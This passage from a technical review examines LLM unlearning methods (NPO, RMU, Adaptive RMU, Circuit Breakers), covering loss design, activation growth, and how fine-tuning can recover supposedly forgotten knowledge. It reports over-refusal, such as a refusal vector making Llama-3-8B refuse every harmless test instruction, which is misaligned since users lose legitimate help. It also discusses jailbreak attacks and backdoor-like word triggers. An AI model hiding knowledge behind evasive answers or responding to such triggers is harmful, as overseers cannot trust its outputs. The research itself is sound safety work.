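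Without the penalty, the model loses most of the knowledge it was meant to keep, even though the forget loss is bounded and stops pushing. The clamp makes a modest difference. The paper counts the NPO version as a catastrophic failure, but that model kept its general knowledge and failed to forget the books.

BLADE can also forget too much. On TOFU with twenty authors to forget, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained with BLADE gives the true answers an average probability of 0.009, while a model retrained without those authors gives them 0.116. The paper's overall score keeps rising as these probabilities fall, so BLADE scores 0.803 and the retrained model only 0.677. On forget questions, BLADE sometimes produces strings that aren't language, which Toufikuzzaman and colleagues defend as less misleading than a plausible false answer. When they fine-tuned the unlearned models on the forget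 set for one epoch, the overall score fell by 69 per cent on average, which shows that much of the information was easy to restore.

A push that stops helps limit activation growth, because the forget loss no longer drives it once every position passes the threshold. But the loss does not penalise large activations. Training could reach the threshold by adding a huge vector that drowns out the content of the text, and the loss would still be zero.

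### The margin cliff

A fading push can also become too weak to suppress the answer reliably. In July 2026, Yin and colleagues called a forget loss "token-saturating" if its slope with respect to the correct token's logit goes to zero as that token's probability $p$ does. NPO is token-saturating in practice, because its slope shrinks at least as fast as a multiple of $p^{\beta}$. So is JensUn, which trains the model towards a target that gives the correct token almost no probability.

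The retain loss may counteract the forget loss. In TOFU, about 44 per cent of the distinct word pairs in the forget questions and answers also occur in the retain set, so training on retained text can make some forget tokens more likely. As the push from the forget loss fades, the two effects can balance while the correct answer is still fairly likely.

Yin and colleagues used the same margin as for gradient difference, which is the correct token's log-probability minus its strongest competitor's, where the model is least certain. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama, the retrained model's margin is −4.01, meaning the competitor is typically 55 times as likely as the correct token. After unlearning with 14 different methods, the margins ranged from −2.33 to −0.14, so the competitor was only about 1.2 to 10 times as likely. Across three model sizes, the unlearned model's margin was higher than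 the retrained model's in 41 of 42 cases. Yin and colleagues call this pattern the margin cliff.

This matters because the unlearned answers are easy to recover. The researchers fine-tuned each unlearned 1-billion-parameter model on twenty forget examples and tested it on the rest. Its outputs had an average ROUGE-L overlap of 0.41 with the true answers. Models with higher margins tended to recover more, with correlations of 0.69, 0.65 and 0.45 for the three sizes. Seven variants of NPO designed to be more robust did worse than plain NPO, recovering more of the answers (an average overlap of 0.41, compared with 0.35).

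The proof explains only part of the pattern. A competitor's probability can't exceed 1 − p, where p is the correct token's probability, so the margin is never below log(p/(1 − p)). If the average of this quantity is above the retrained model's margin, the unlearned model's margin must be too, and measurements confirm this condition in 34 of the 42 cases. But the paper assumes without proof that the retain loss keeps this average that high. A fading push makes the assumption plausible for the NPO family and JensUn. Fading can't be the whole explanation, though, because the other four methods, including gradient difference, have a push that doesn't fade at low probability, and most of their models ended in the same range.

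Yin and colleagues propose Margin Calibration, a short further round of training on a model that has already been through unlearning. It adds a term for each answer token,

$$\ell = \frac{1}{\kappa}\log\left(1 + e^{\kappa(m - m_{\text{ref}})}\right)$$

where m is the model's margin, $m_{\text{ref}}$ is the retrained model's margin on the same token and κ is 5. The slope with respect to m is 0.993 when the margin is one unit too high, 0.5 when the two margins match and 0.007 when it is one unit too low. The push therefore stays strong for an unlikely token as long as its margin is above the reference. The original method's loss keeps running alongside this term, and a small penalty keeps the model's answers to unrelated instructions close to the retrained model's.

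Calibration reduced recovery for all 14 methods, from an average ROUGE-L of 0.41 to 0.18. It also reduced average TOFU utility from 0.27 to 0.11. Some of that loss seems specific to TOFU, since MMLU accuracy at the two larger sizes stayed within three points for 11 of the 14 methods. However, one of the smallest models ended with a utility of zero. A model that damaged may fail to relearn answers because it can't produce much correct text. Only two of the 14 smallest models reached a forget quality of 0.05 after calibration, although none had before.

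In ordinary use there is no retrained model to supply $m_{\text{ref}}$. A version that uses the original model's margins instead resisted relearning almost as well, with an average ROUGE-L 0.023 higher, but utility fell further, to 0.07.

Calibration also brings back very large differences between logits. On the smallest model, margins ended on average 30.8 below the retrained model's, and 91 below for gradient difference. The difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between their logits, so these are logit gaps of tens of units. One likely cause is that the term averages over every token in an answer. Tokens share weights, so lowering the few that are still above their reference can push others far below their own. The penalty on unrelated instructions limits changes in the model's outputs on that text, but no term limits activation size.

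### Damage and evasive answers

A method that prevents complete collapse can still do a lot of damage. When Toufikuzzaman and colleagues tested the 1-billion-parameter Llama, utility after NPO was 0.60 with two authors to forget, 0.45 with ten and 0.39 with twenty. After gradient ascent, it was 0.60, 0.01 and zero. SimNPO, a version of NPO that doesn't need the original model for comparison, kept utility at 0.60 throughout, but the model still gave the answers it was meant to forget an average probability of about 0.85.

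Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, looked at what such models produce after unlearning hazardous biology, using Zephyr-7B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Models trained with ascent-based methods, which they say include NPO, lost much of their general knowledge and ability to follow instructions, and sometimes repeated odd tokens.

On multiple-choice questions, these models often picked an added fifth option, "I don't know", which looks like an honest admission. To test this, the researchers replaced its text with an irrelevant sentence about the weather in California, and the models picked it about as often. They had mostly learned to avoid the first four positions. When the option's position was randomised, models trained with NPO chose "I don't know" 19 per cent of the time and the irrelevant sentence 18 per cent, both close to the 20 per cent expected by chance.

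Gu and colleagues also found that ascent-based models put very large logits on a few tokens, some of them irrelevant to the question, so the first token of the answer had very low entropy. A growing gap between logits produces this kind of output, and NPO slows that growth without ending it. Clamped entropy instead pushes towards a flat distribution.

Training a model directly to refuse avoids ascent but can hide the knowledge instead of removing it. One refusal-trained model in the same study said "I don't know" to many open questions but still scored well on multiple-choice questions about the same material. In another test, Gu and colleagues added refusal training to a model that had already unlearned the material by a different method. It refused 63 per cent of questions at first, but a follow-up cut the share it kept refusing to 26 per cent. Zhang and colleagues found that refusal training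 can also make models say "I don't know" to common-sense questions.

### Other labels, and unlearning without ascent

UNDIAL, one of the 14 methods that Yin and colleagues test, gives the model a target it can reach. It lowers the correct token's logit in the original model's output by a fixed amount and trains the model to match the resulting probabilities. The slope on the correct token's logit is p − q, where p is the token's current probability and q is its target probability, so the push stops when the two are equal. In the smallest Llama, however, UNDIAL's margin was −0.14, the closest of the 14 to ranking the correct answer first again. A finite target keeps logits from growing without limit, but it removes the answer only if it is low enough.

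Pang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning*, mix each forget example with K − 1 "normal" examples. In TOFU these are similar answers from the retain set or, where none is close enough, a safe reply such as "I don't know". With a smoothing rate r, the training program minimises

$$-\left(1 - \tfrac{K-1}{K}\,r\right)L_{\text{forget}} - \tfrac{r}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K-1} L_{\text{normal}}^{(k)}$$

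where each L is the ordinary next-word loss. Setting r to zero gives plain ascent. With a negative r the model learns the normal examples, but the push away from the forget example also becomes stronger. For r = −4 and K = 5, the weights are −4.2 on the forget loss and +0.8 on each of the four normal losses. The objective can therefore still fall without limit, as in gradient difference, because the forget loss has no upper limit.

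In tests by Pang and colleagues, the benefit varied by model. When the models had to forget two TOFU authors, the best rates raised forget quality from 0.05 to 0.40 on OPT-2.7B and to 0.10 on Phi-1.5, but only matched plain ascent on Llama-2-7B, at 0.007. The best rate also differed between models, so a developer would have to search for it.

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?*, avoid ascent by first doing the opposite of unlearning. They train a copy of the model to memorise the forget set even better, with a penalty for changing its predictions on retained text. They then start from the original weights and move in the reverse direction:

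$$\theta_{\text{forget}} = \theta_{\text{ref}} + \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{ref}} - \theta_{\text{mem}})$$

Memorisation uses ordinary descent on losses that can't go below zero, so it avoids the runaway push of ascent. The reversal is a single step of known length, α times the distance memorisation moved the weights. It works if the model's outputs change roughly in proportion to its weights over that step, which is less safe to assume as α grows. The paper proves that the memorisation run converges without collapse, but the proof doesn't cover the model after the reversal.

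On TOFU with Llama-2-7B, forget quality rose from 0.015 at α = 0.5 to 0.063 at α = 4, then fell to 0.032 at α = 8. Utility stayed between 0.63 and 0.65, close to the original model's 0.63. Gradient ascent scored 0.014 on forget quality and NPO scored 0.007, but three other baselines reached 0.054. Huang and colleagues' method therefore has a clear advantage over gradient ascent and a small one over the best alternatives. The fixed step limits how far the weights move, but a small change in weights can still produce a large change in activations, and neither the memorisation loss nor the reversal limits activation length.

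## RMU and Adaptive RMU, which fix the target length

A loss on the model's output can be satisfied by activations of any length. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues released with the WMDP benchmark, instead trains the model's activations on text from the forget set to match one particular vector, whose length the developer chooses.

### The loss and its minimum

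RMU begins by drawing a random vector with every entry between 0 and 1. It scales this vector to length 1 and keeps it fixed for the whole run. If u is the scaled vector and h is the activation of a forget token at the chosen layer, the token's forget loss and its gradient are

$$L = \lVert h - c\,u \rVert^2, \qquad \nabla_h L = 2(h - c\,u)$$

The steering coefficient c sets the length of the target. RMU averages the loss over all forget tokens and adds the activation-based retain loss, weighted by α. Training changes only the chosen layer and the two before it.

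Split h into a component a along u and a part of length b at right angles to it. The loss becomes (a − c)² + b², which is zero only when a equals c and b is zero, so that h has length c. The gradient moves a towards c from either side. Suppose h starts with length 3, at right angles to u, and c is 6.5. Its distance from the target is 7.2. If training could adjust the activation directly, with a learning rate of 0.1, each step would remove a fifth of the remaining distance, leaving only 0.08 after 20 steps.

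RMU's loss therefore has its minimum at a finite activation size, and it penalises activations that grow past that size. (Circuit Breakers, a later method, compares only directions, so it doesn't control size.) But RMU's target applies only at one layer and only on forget text. The loss doesn't directly limit the weights, or the activations on text that resembles neither the forget set nor the retain set. Setting c to 1,000 also pushes activations toward a length of 1,000, which may be far outside the model's normal range.

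RMU worked much better than the alternatives available in early 2024. On Zephyr-7B, Li and colleagues report that it cut biology accuracy from 63.7 to 31.2 per cent and cybersecurity accuracy from 44.0 to 28.2, while MMLU fell only from 58.1 to 57.1. The three older methods they tried left biology accuracy at 43.8 or higher and lowered MMLU by 7 to 17 points. RMU also worked on larger models, cutting biology accuracy from 75.3 to 30.7 on Yi-34B and from 74.8 to 34.0 on Mixtral-8x7B, while lowering MMLU by two points or less.

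### A large vector without meaning

On prompts about hazardous biology or cybersecurity, the activations of an RMU-trained Zephyr-7B match the original model's in the early layers. At the trained layer, their direction diverges sharply from the original's and their length jumps. The usual interpretation is that RMU fills the residual stream with "junk", a large vector that carries no information about the prompt. The model then tends to produce repeated or broken text.

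Normalisation explains why this works. If the original content of length 3 survives and the model adds a vector of length 6.5 at right angles to it, the content's share of the normalised result falls to 0.42. With a vector of length 300, the share is 0.01. Li and colleagues' earlier version of the method, CUT, built its vector from keywords for each subject. Their experiments led them to a similar conclusion, that the effect came from the activations' length and not their direction.

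Training can reach the target most simply by attaching the junk vector to the model's existing ability to recognise a topic. In the released code, training changes only the matrices that write each MLP's output into the stream, so neurons that respond to text about viruses can keep responding to it but write u instead of their previous output. *Fantastic Directions and Where to Find Them* (duahaulaplanh, 2026) found signs of this in Gemma-2-2B, where features for words about infectious diseases helped to build the junk vector after RMU.

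The same analysis found that the junk directions for biology and cybersecurity had a cosine similarity above 0.8 in many layers, and interpreted this as a sign of one mechanism shared across topics. The loss alone could produce most of that similarity. If both topics use the same u, their targets are identical. Even two separate draws of u have a cosine similarity of about 0.75 in a space with thousands of dimensions, because all their entries are positive.

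Much of the accuracy that RMU removes can return, so at least some of the knowledge remains in the model.

A fixed target also makes some attacks fail for reasons that have little to do with forgetting. Li and colleagues used gradients to search for a string of tokens that would make the model answer a harmful question, trying one question on each subject. The search succeeded on the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps, but after RMU the model still produced gibberish at 2,500 steps. Dang and colleagues explain that if the activation is close to cu whatever the prompt contains, changing a token in the prompt hardly changes the output, so the search has almost no gradient to follow. This would happen whether or not the knowledge was still in the weights.

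### What the coefficient changes

Li and colleagues set c to 6.5 for Zephyr-7B and to 300 for Yi-34B and Mixtral, a 46-fold difference, although the task and loss were the same. On Yi-34B, the norms on forget text "blow up" after about 200 steps. The loss pushes these norms toward the target of 300, so the rise is expected and doesn't by itself mean that the run has become unstable.

Dang and colleagues varied c on Zephyr-7B, targeting layer 7. As c rose, the activations on forget text aligned more closely with u, until most had a cosine similarity to it near 1. At the loss's minimum the similarity would be 1 for any positive c, so the dependence on c must come from training that stops short of the minimum. If an activation differs from its target only by a component of length 3 perpendicular to u, the similarity is 0.55 when c is 2, 0.91 when c is 6.5 and 0.998 when c is 50.

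The paper's derivation of this link is less convincing than the measurement. It solves for the value of c at which the target would change the output of later layers least, but c is fixed during training, and unlearning requires a large change in that output.

A larger c lowered WMDP accuracy further and faster, but also caused a significant drop on MMLU. Forget and retain text pass through the same weights, so some of the vector probably leaks into the activations on ordinary text. If 1 per cent of it does, the leaked part has length 0.065 when c is 6.5 and 3 when c is 300. A larger α would reduce the leak, but it would also reduce the change on forget text.

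RMU also makes the model less confident. Dang and colleagues had the models generate 30 tokens for each of 3,260 WMDP questions and recorded the highest logit at every token. These top logits were generally lower after RMU, probably because the residual stream now points in a direction that doesn't match any token's row of the output matrix well. The extra length cannot be the direct cause, because the final normalisation removes it.

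Dang and colleagues predicted that the logits would be random. They assumed that each forget activation equals cu plus a small random error, and showed that the logits would then follow a normal distribution whose spread could grow with c. The measured top logits were roughly normal but less spread out than the original model's, which supports the claim about low confidence more than the claim about randomness.

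### Why later layers resist

With c fixed at 6.5, Dang and colleagues applied RMU to Zephyr-7B at each layer from 3 to 31 in turn. In layers 3 to 10, the forget activations started shorter than 6.5 and grew quickly towards it, and RMU worked. From layer 11 on, they started longer than 6.5 and hardly changed. The forget loss did not converge, and WMDP accuracy stayed high. They conclude that c should exceed the original length of the activations.

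The pattern is clear, but the paper doesn't establish its cause. Nothing in the loss prevents an activation from shrinking. If two activations at right angles to u have lengths 3 and 20, their distances from the target are 7.2 and 21.0, so the gradient is almost three times as strong for the longer one. The gradient should therefore be strongest in the layers where the method had no effect.

The residual stream is probably one obstacle to shortening activations. The three trained layers can lengthen an activation by adding the same vector for every hazardous token, but to shorten one they have to subtract what all the earlier layers have added, which differs from token to token. The heavily weighted retain loss makes shortening harder still, since the model also uses the same weights for ordinary text.

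Later layers may also be harder to disturb. Dang and colleagues added a fixed noise vector to the average forget activation and measured the relative change in each layer's output. The change was smaller in deeper layers, as expected if activations are longer there. A target of length 6.5 might therefore do little damage late in the network, even if training reached it.

### Adaptive RMU

Adaptive RMU, which the same paper introduces, makes the target length depend on the original activations:

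$$L = \big\lVert h - \beta\,\lVert h_{\text{orig}} \rVert\, u \big\rVert^2$$

Here $h_{\text{orig}}$ is the frozen model's activation on the same forget text, averaged over its tokens, and β is a scaling factor. Suppose the average has length 4 at an early layer and 40 at a later one. With β = 5, the target lengths are 20 and 200. RMU with c = 6.5 would use a target length of 6.5 at both layers, about 1.6 times the original length at the early layer and about a sixth of it at the later one. The frozen model already runs during training, so the extra calculation adds almost no compute.

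The researchers tried β values of 2, 3, 5 and 10 and report results for 5. On Zephyr-7B, with layer 7 as the target, accuracy in per cent was:

| Model | Biology | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.7 | 43.5 | 58.1 |
| RMU | 28.8 | 28.8 | 56.8 |
| Adaptive RMU | 23.7 | 26.5 | 55.0 |

Adaptive RMU lowers accuracy on both hazardous subjects to about chance, but it loses 3.1 points on MMLU, while RMU loses 1.3. This comparison is weak evidence of whether adapting the target helps, because at a single layer, if forget passages have similar activation lengths, Adaptive RMU is close to RMU with a different c. A larger c lowers accuracy on both the hazardous subjects and MMLU, so ordinary RMU might match Adaptive RMU's scores if c were tuned.

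Results across layers are a fairer test, because no single c can suit every layer. In layers 3 to 10, Adaptive RMU lowered average accuracy by 13.1 points more than RMU on biology and by 3.6 points more on cybersecurity. In layers 11 to 31, the extra reductions were 15.6 and 9.6 points. Much of the earlier failure therefore came from a target that was too short.

But target length can't be the only reason. The next table gives biology accuracy followed by MMLU accuracy for three other models after Adaptive RMU with β = 5.

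| Trained layer | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Yi-6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 71.2 / 62.0 | 67.3 / 58.7 | 64.8 / 60.0 |
| 7 | 29.3 / 60.0 | 26.3 / 55.7 | 26.1 / 56.5 |
| 11 | 64.9 / 61.3 | 27.6 / 35.1 | 27.4 / 48.1 |
| 17 | 35.5 / 61.3 | 27.4 / 56.7 | 30.3 / 45.4 |
| 28 | 69.9 / 61.9 | 66.3 / 58.7 | 42.5 / 59.4 |
| 31 | 70.4 / 62.1 | 66.0 / 58.2 | 64.8 / 60.1 |

Every target in this table is five times the original activation length, yet training at layer 28 barely affects Llama-3-8B or Mistral-7B, and training at layer 31 barely affects any of the three models. Training at layer 11 also has little effect on Llama, but training at layer 17 does affect it, even though activations normally get longer with depth. Training at layer 11 makes Mistral unlearn the biology but lowers its MMLU score by 23.6 points.

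Layer 31 is the last layer in these models, so if its activations reached the target, every prompt would produce the same logits and accuracy would fall to chance. Accuracy didn't fall that far, so the activations can't have come close to the target, at least on the test questions. The optimiser may be part of the reason. AdamW typically moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate at each step, so in 500 steps at a rate of 0.00005 a weight can move by about 0.025. That may be too little to make an already long activation five times longer.

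Dang and colleagues acknowledge that β still needs manual tuning. Their method saves work because a developer can search for one β instead of a separate c at every layer. But deeper layers tend to need a larger β, so a single value doesn't suit all layers.

### Damage to ordinary text

RMU lowers accuracy on virology and computer security, the subjects closest to its forget sets, and it has a similar effect in other fields. When Li and colleagues used it to remove international and professional law from Zephyr-7B, accuracy on those subjects fell from 56.7 to 27.8 per cent, but accuracy on jurisprudence, which they wanted to keep, also fell, from 71.3 to 37.0. Adaptive RMU can do broader damage. In a test on economics, law and physics, with layer 7 as the target, it reduced accuracy on all three close to chance and cut accuracy on the rest of MMLU from 58.9 to 39.4.

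Adaptive RMU largely stopped working when Dang and colleagues replaced Wikipedia, as the retain text, with ordinary texts from the same fields as the forget set, biology and cybersecurity. Zephyr-7B's biology accuracy then stayed above 60 per cent at all but three of the 29 layers they tried, and at those three MMLU fell to between 29 and 38 per cent. About a fifth of the words in the biology retain set also occur in the forget set. If the model produces the junk vector by recognising the topic, the forget loss trains it to change its activations on much the same text where the retain loss trains it to preserve them.

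This dependence can also reduce accuracy when a harmless question contains a single hazardous word. In *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025) replaced one wrong answer in each MMLU question with "SARS-CoV-2", a frequent term in the forget set. The right answer stayed the same, but the change reduced accuracy by 19.0 per cent in models unlearned with RMU and by 30.2 per cent in those unlearned with Adaptive RMU. Methods that work on output probabilities did worse, with an average fall of 43.3 per cent across six versions of NPO and related losses.

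Dang and colleagues compare this to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. RMU trains the model to respond to certain words with a fixed vector, and it does so even when the rest of the prompt is harmless. A larger c or β made the problem worse in their tests, so they recommend early layers, where a shorter target is enough. A multiple-choice test before and after unlearning would miss this damage unless some of its questions contained those words.

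### Adding noise to the retained activations

Dang and colleagues propose a remedy called Random Noise Augmentation. For each retain example, it adds a small random vector δ to the frozen model's activation, and the retain loss compares the trained model's activation with this noisy version. This is meant to make the model less sensitive to small disturbances, such as the one a forget word causes. The method recovered 34.2 per cent of the lost accuracy for RMU and 81.7 per cent for Adaptive RMU. WMDP accuracy remained stable, and scores on eight other benchmarks mostly changed by less than a point. Too much noise lowered accuracy again.

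The reason for the improvement is less clear. If the noise enters at the layer where the retain loss compares activations, the average loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - (h_{\text{orig}} + \delta)\rVert^2 = \lVert h - h_{\text{orig}}\rVert^2 + d\,\nu$$

where d is the number of entries in the vector and ν is the variance of the noise in each entry. The last term doesn't depend on the weights, so on average the gradient is the same as without noise. Any benefit must then come from the scatter that the noise adds to individual updates, or from the smaller steps that AdamW takes when gradients are noisy.

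The paper's theorem instead assumes that the trained model's own activations carry the noise, and estimates the probability that the model cancels the effect of a forget word. The estimate rises with the amount of noise but never exceeds one half, so the guarantee is modest even if the assumption holds. Dang and colleagues also say that the method makes forget words less reliable as triggers but doesn't erase knowledge.

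Averaging also explains why RMU has to keep u fixed. In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained Zephyr-7B's activations towards their original values plus a random vector. With one fixed vector, average WMDP accuracy fell from 54.4 to 26.5 per cent. With a new vector at every step, it fell only to 53.1 per cent, and the activations kept a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the original model's. The new vectors pointed in different directions, so their effects largely cancelled out.

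### Targets with a meaning

RMU ignores what the original activation contains. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises RMU-type methods for this and argues for changing selected features instead, because hazardous and harmless knowledge overlap in the same parts of the activation space. *Beyond forgetting* keeps the large added vector but gives it a meaning. Its main variant uses the target

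$$h_{\text{orig}} + c\,\lambda$$

where λ is a vector of length 1 that represents a concept such as truthfulness or refusal. The researchers find it by training a simple classifier on activations from two sets of prompts that differ in that concept, then scaling the classifier's weights to length 1. The target can't be longer than the original activation by more than c, so size remains bounded, and the bound follows the original length from layer to layer.

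These targets removed about as much hazardous knowledge as random ones, which fits the view that length matters more than direction for forgetting. But direction affects the model's other behaviour. With a truthfulness vector, Zephyr-7B's accuracy on one version of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose from 39.0 to 44.9 per cent, while a random vector left it almost unchanged. With a refusal vector, the share of harmless test instructions that Llama-3-8B refused rose from 3.8 to 100 per cent. Its MMLU accuracy fell by only 1.3 points, so a developer who checked only WMDP and MMLU would have missed the increase in refusals.

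The harmless instructions weren't in the forget set, so the added vector had spread to ordinary prompts. A random vector may spread in the same way and be harder to notice, because it doesn't correspond to any recognisable behaviour.

A second variant removes a concept from the activation instead of adding one. Its target is

$$h_{\text{orig}} - c\,\langle h_{\text{orig}}, \lambda\rangle\,\lambda$$

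where the angle brackets stand for the dot product, the size of the activation's component along λ. When c is 1 the target has no such component, and for any c between 0 and 2 it can't be longer than the original activation. At such settings, any forgetting has to come from the change in content and not from added length.

Removing the truthfulness direction lowered Zephyr-7B's WMDP accuracy from 54.4 to 32.9 per cent, but MMLU accuracy also fell by 6.4 points and the model became less truthful. Removing a random direction lowered WMDP accuracy only to 50.2 per cent, because an activation has almost no component along a random direction in a space with so many dimensions.

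## Circuit Breakers, a loss that ignores length

RMU needs a new target length for each model and layer. Circuit Breakers avoids this by leaving length out of the forget loss. Zou, Phan and colleagues designed it in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) to stop chat models from giving harmful answers even when a user's prompt gets past their refusals. Others have since used it to unlearn hazardous knowledge, including Sondej and Yang, who found that it tends to make activations grow.

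### The loss and the reasons for it

For each token of harmful text, the loss compares the activation h of the model in training with the original activation $h_0$:

$$L_{\text{forget}} = \max\left(0,\; \frac{h \cdot h_0}{\lVert h \rVert\,\lVert h_0 \rVert}\right)$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The loss clips it at zero, so training stops pushing the activation once the vectors are at right angles and doesn't go on to reverse it. The retain loss is the distance $\lVert h - h_0 \rVert$ on harmless text.

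During training, the weight on the forget loss falls from α to α/2, while the weight on the retain loss rises from zero to α/2. At step t of T, these weights are α(1 − t/2T) and αt/2T. Zou and colleagues train for 150 steps, with α at 5 for Mistral-7B and 10 for Llama-3-8B. They apply the forget loss at layers 10 and 20 and train only LoRA adapters, in layers 0 to 20.

An uncensored model writes the harmful requests and answers. Llama-3 refuses many such requests, so for this model the researchers often drop the request and keep only the harmful answer. The activations then come from a model partway through a harmful answer, which is the state the researchers want to disrupt.

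They chose the cosine partly because RMU's loss needs extensive tuning of the target length. They also considered scaling both the activation and a random target to length 1, but decided a random target was unnecessary. They reasoned that an activation at right angles to the original should be as unhelpful as possible for whatever the original was doing.

In Zou and colleagues' tests on Llama-3-8B, six kinds of attack succeeded 2.5 per cent of the time on average after training with the cosine loss, and 9.7 per cent of the time when the target was a new random vector with positive entries at every step. Training failed when the random vectors were centred on zero, probably because such vectors cancel out over many steps, whereas positive ones share a common direction. RMU's loss also failed to converge. Zou and colleagues describe its target as a unit vector. If they didn't scale it up, it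 may have been too short, since Dang and colleagues found that RMU fails when the target is shorter than the original activation.

The choice was less clear on Mistral-7B. Attacks succeeded less often with RMU's loss than with the cosine loss (2.8 per cent against 7.0), but the model also scored lower on MT-Bench, a conversation test marked out of 10 (7.1 against 7.5). In the main results, averaged over ten settings, Circuit Breakers cut the rate of harmful answers from 76.7 to 9.8 per cent on Mistral and from 38.1 to 3.8 per cent on Llama-3. General test scores fell by less than 1 per cent.

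### Lowering the cosine without removing anything

As in the earlier cosine-loss example, training can lower the loss by leaving the original activation intact and adding a perpendicular vector k times as long. The cosine is then $1/\sqrt{1+k^2}$, so at k = 10 the loss has fallen by 90 per cent without removing any of the original activation. The loss would reach zero only if the added vector were infinitely long, so the clip never takes effect. Sondej and Yang point out this flaw and note that the added vector can disrupt the model.

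Other changes to the activation bring the loss to zero at a finite length. Training can turn the activation without lengthening it, for example from (3, 4) to (−4, 3), which has the same length of 5 and a cosine of zero with the original. It can also add a vector that points slightly against the original. If that vector has a cosine of −0.1 with the original, the loss reaches zero once the vector is ten times as long as the original. In general, the required length is the original length divided by the absolute value of that negative cosine, so a nearly perpendicular vector has to be very long.

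A loss of zero doesn't show that the information has gone, even when activations keep their normal length. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes the aim of Circuit Breakers as scrambling the processing of harmful text so that all linearly encoded information about it disappears. But replacing each pair of entries (x, y) in every activation with (−y, x) would also bring the loss to zero, because each new activation is at right angles to its original. Its length would be unchanged, and a simple linear map could recover all of the original. Later layers would still fail at first, because they were trained to use the information in its old directions.

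### What the gradient does to length

Multiplying h by any positive number leaves the cosine unchanged, so the slope of the loss along h is zero. The gradient must therefore lie at right angles to h. Writing θ for the angle between h and $h_0$, and a hat for a vector scaled to length 1, the gradient of the cosine is

$$\nabla_h \cos\theta = \frac{1}{\lVert h \rVert}\left(\hat h_0 - \cos\theta\;\hat h\right), \qquad \lVert \nabla_h \cos\theta \rVert = \frac{\sin\theta}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

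Taking the dot product of the bracket with $\hat h$ gives cos θ − cos θ = 0, which confirms that the two are perpendicular. *Deep Metric Learning with Spherical Embedding* (2020) proves this property for a class of angle-based losses. *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?* (2026) points out that the gradient of a dot-product loss, by contrast, can change both direction and length.

When a Circuit Breakers run begins, h equals $h_0$, so θ and the gradient are both zero. In exact arithmetic, the forget loss would never begin to change the model. Presumably small rounding errors produce the first nonzero gradient, which an optimiser such as AdamW can then amplify.

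By Pythagoras's theorem, a step at right angles to a vector can't shorten it. With a learning rate of η,

$$\lVert h_{\text{new}} \rVert^2 = \lVert h \rVert^2 + \eta^2\,\frac{\sin^2\theta}{\lVert h \rVert^2}$$

In *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning*, Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues (2025) work out the consequences for image models trained with cosine losses. Every step applied directly to a vector lengthens it, and a longer vector turns more slowly. The turning speed falls with the square of the length, because a longer vector has a smaller gradient and a step of a given size turns it through a smaller angle.

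The lengthening can be very small, though. Suppose h has length 1 and starts about 6 degrees from $h_0$. If training could adjust h directly with a learning rate of 0.1, h would reach a right angle to $h_0$ after about 33 steps, with a length of only 1.05. If both vectors had length 10, the same turn would take about 3,000 steps.

So nothing in the cosine loss opposes growth, but that doesn't prove that a given run will grow. Real training changes weights that many tokens share. If a matrix W produces $h_i = W x_i$ for token i, and $g_j$ is the loss gradient at token j, one step of gradient descent changes $h_i$ by

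$$\Delta h_i = -\eta \sum_j (x_j \cdot x_i)\, g_j$$

The term for token i is at right angles to $h_i$, but the terms for other tokens need not be, so they can lengthen or shorten $h_i$. Draganov and colleagues saw vectors shrink in one of their image models even without weight decay, a standard penalty that pulls weights towards zero, and they attributed this to shared weights.

Because a language model applies the same weights to every token, this loss probably makes activations grow. Rotating each activation away from its original requires a different change for each token, whereas adding one long vector to every harmful token's activation lowers all their cosine similarities with the originals at once. A low-rank adapter can easily learn to do this. The gradient's 1/‖h‖ factor would slow the growth under plain gradient descent, but AdamW largely cancels this effect. Sondej and Yang's training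 does too, since it rescales every forget update to a fixed size.

### Measured growth

Sondej and Yang report that methods driven by cosine similarity tend to increase activation norms. To reach this conclusion, they compared three losses on Llama-3.1-8B, measuring the norm at layer 6. They applied their own filter to the weight updates for all three, so the comparison doesn't exactly reproduce Circuit Breakers as published.

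Zou and colleagues had already seen this in the original method, which doesn't directly control norms during training. They write that norms "often dramatically increase" once the model's processing of a harmful answer breaks down. They gave Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B the opening words of a harmful answer and compared activations with and without Circuit Breakers. The activations changed little at layer 5, which comes before the layers where the loss applies. From layer 10 on, both their cosine similarity and their norms changed sharply, often before the model had generated a word of its own.

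On another prompt, norms rose clearly at layer 20 in both models but not at layer 10, even though the cosines changed and the same loss applies at both layers. This fits the calculation above, in which an activation can turn without getting much longer.

On a third prompt, where a disguised spelling delayed the breakdown, Mistral's cosines fell only slightly while norms in later layers rose greatly. If both changes occurred at the same layers, most of the added length must lie along the original direction, because a long perpendicular vector would have cut the cosine sharply. In that case, adding perpendicular vectors can't be the only source of growth. Large growth does happen, but a handful of prompts is too few to tell how common it is.

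Zou and colleagues suggest that a developer could train a simple classifier to detect the breakdown from the activations, then stop the model and tell the user that the request is considered harmful.

### What the retain loss restrains

The retain loss in Circuit Breakers does depend on length. If an activation on harmless text doubles in length without changing direction, its cosine similarity with the original is still 1, but its distance from the original equals its original length. Sondej and Yang use the same kind of loss, which discourages the model from adding the long vector to every activation.

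Like RMU's retain loss, the retain loss in Circuit Breakers limits activation growth on harmful text only indirectly. If the adapters can distinguish harmful from harmless text, they can add a vector of length 100 to harmful tokens and nothing to harmless ones, and the retain loss stays at zero.

RMU's retain loss squares the distance between an activation and its original value, so the pull back towards the original doubles when the distance doubles. Circuit Breakers uses the plain distance, $\lVert h - h_0 \rVert$, whose gradient has length 1 whether the activation is 0.1 or 100 away. A badly distorted token therefore gets no stronger correction than a slightly distorted one.

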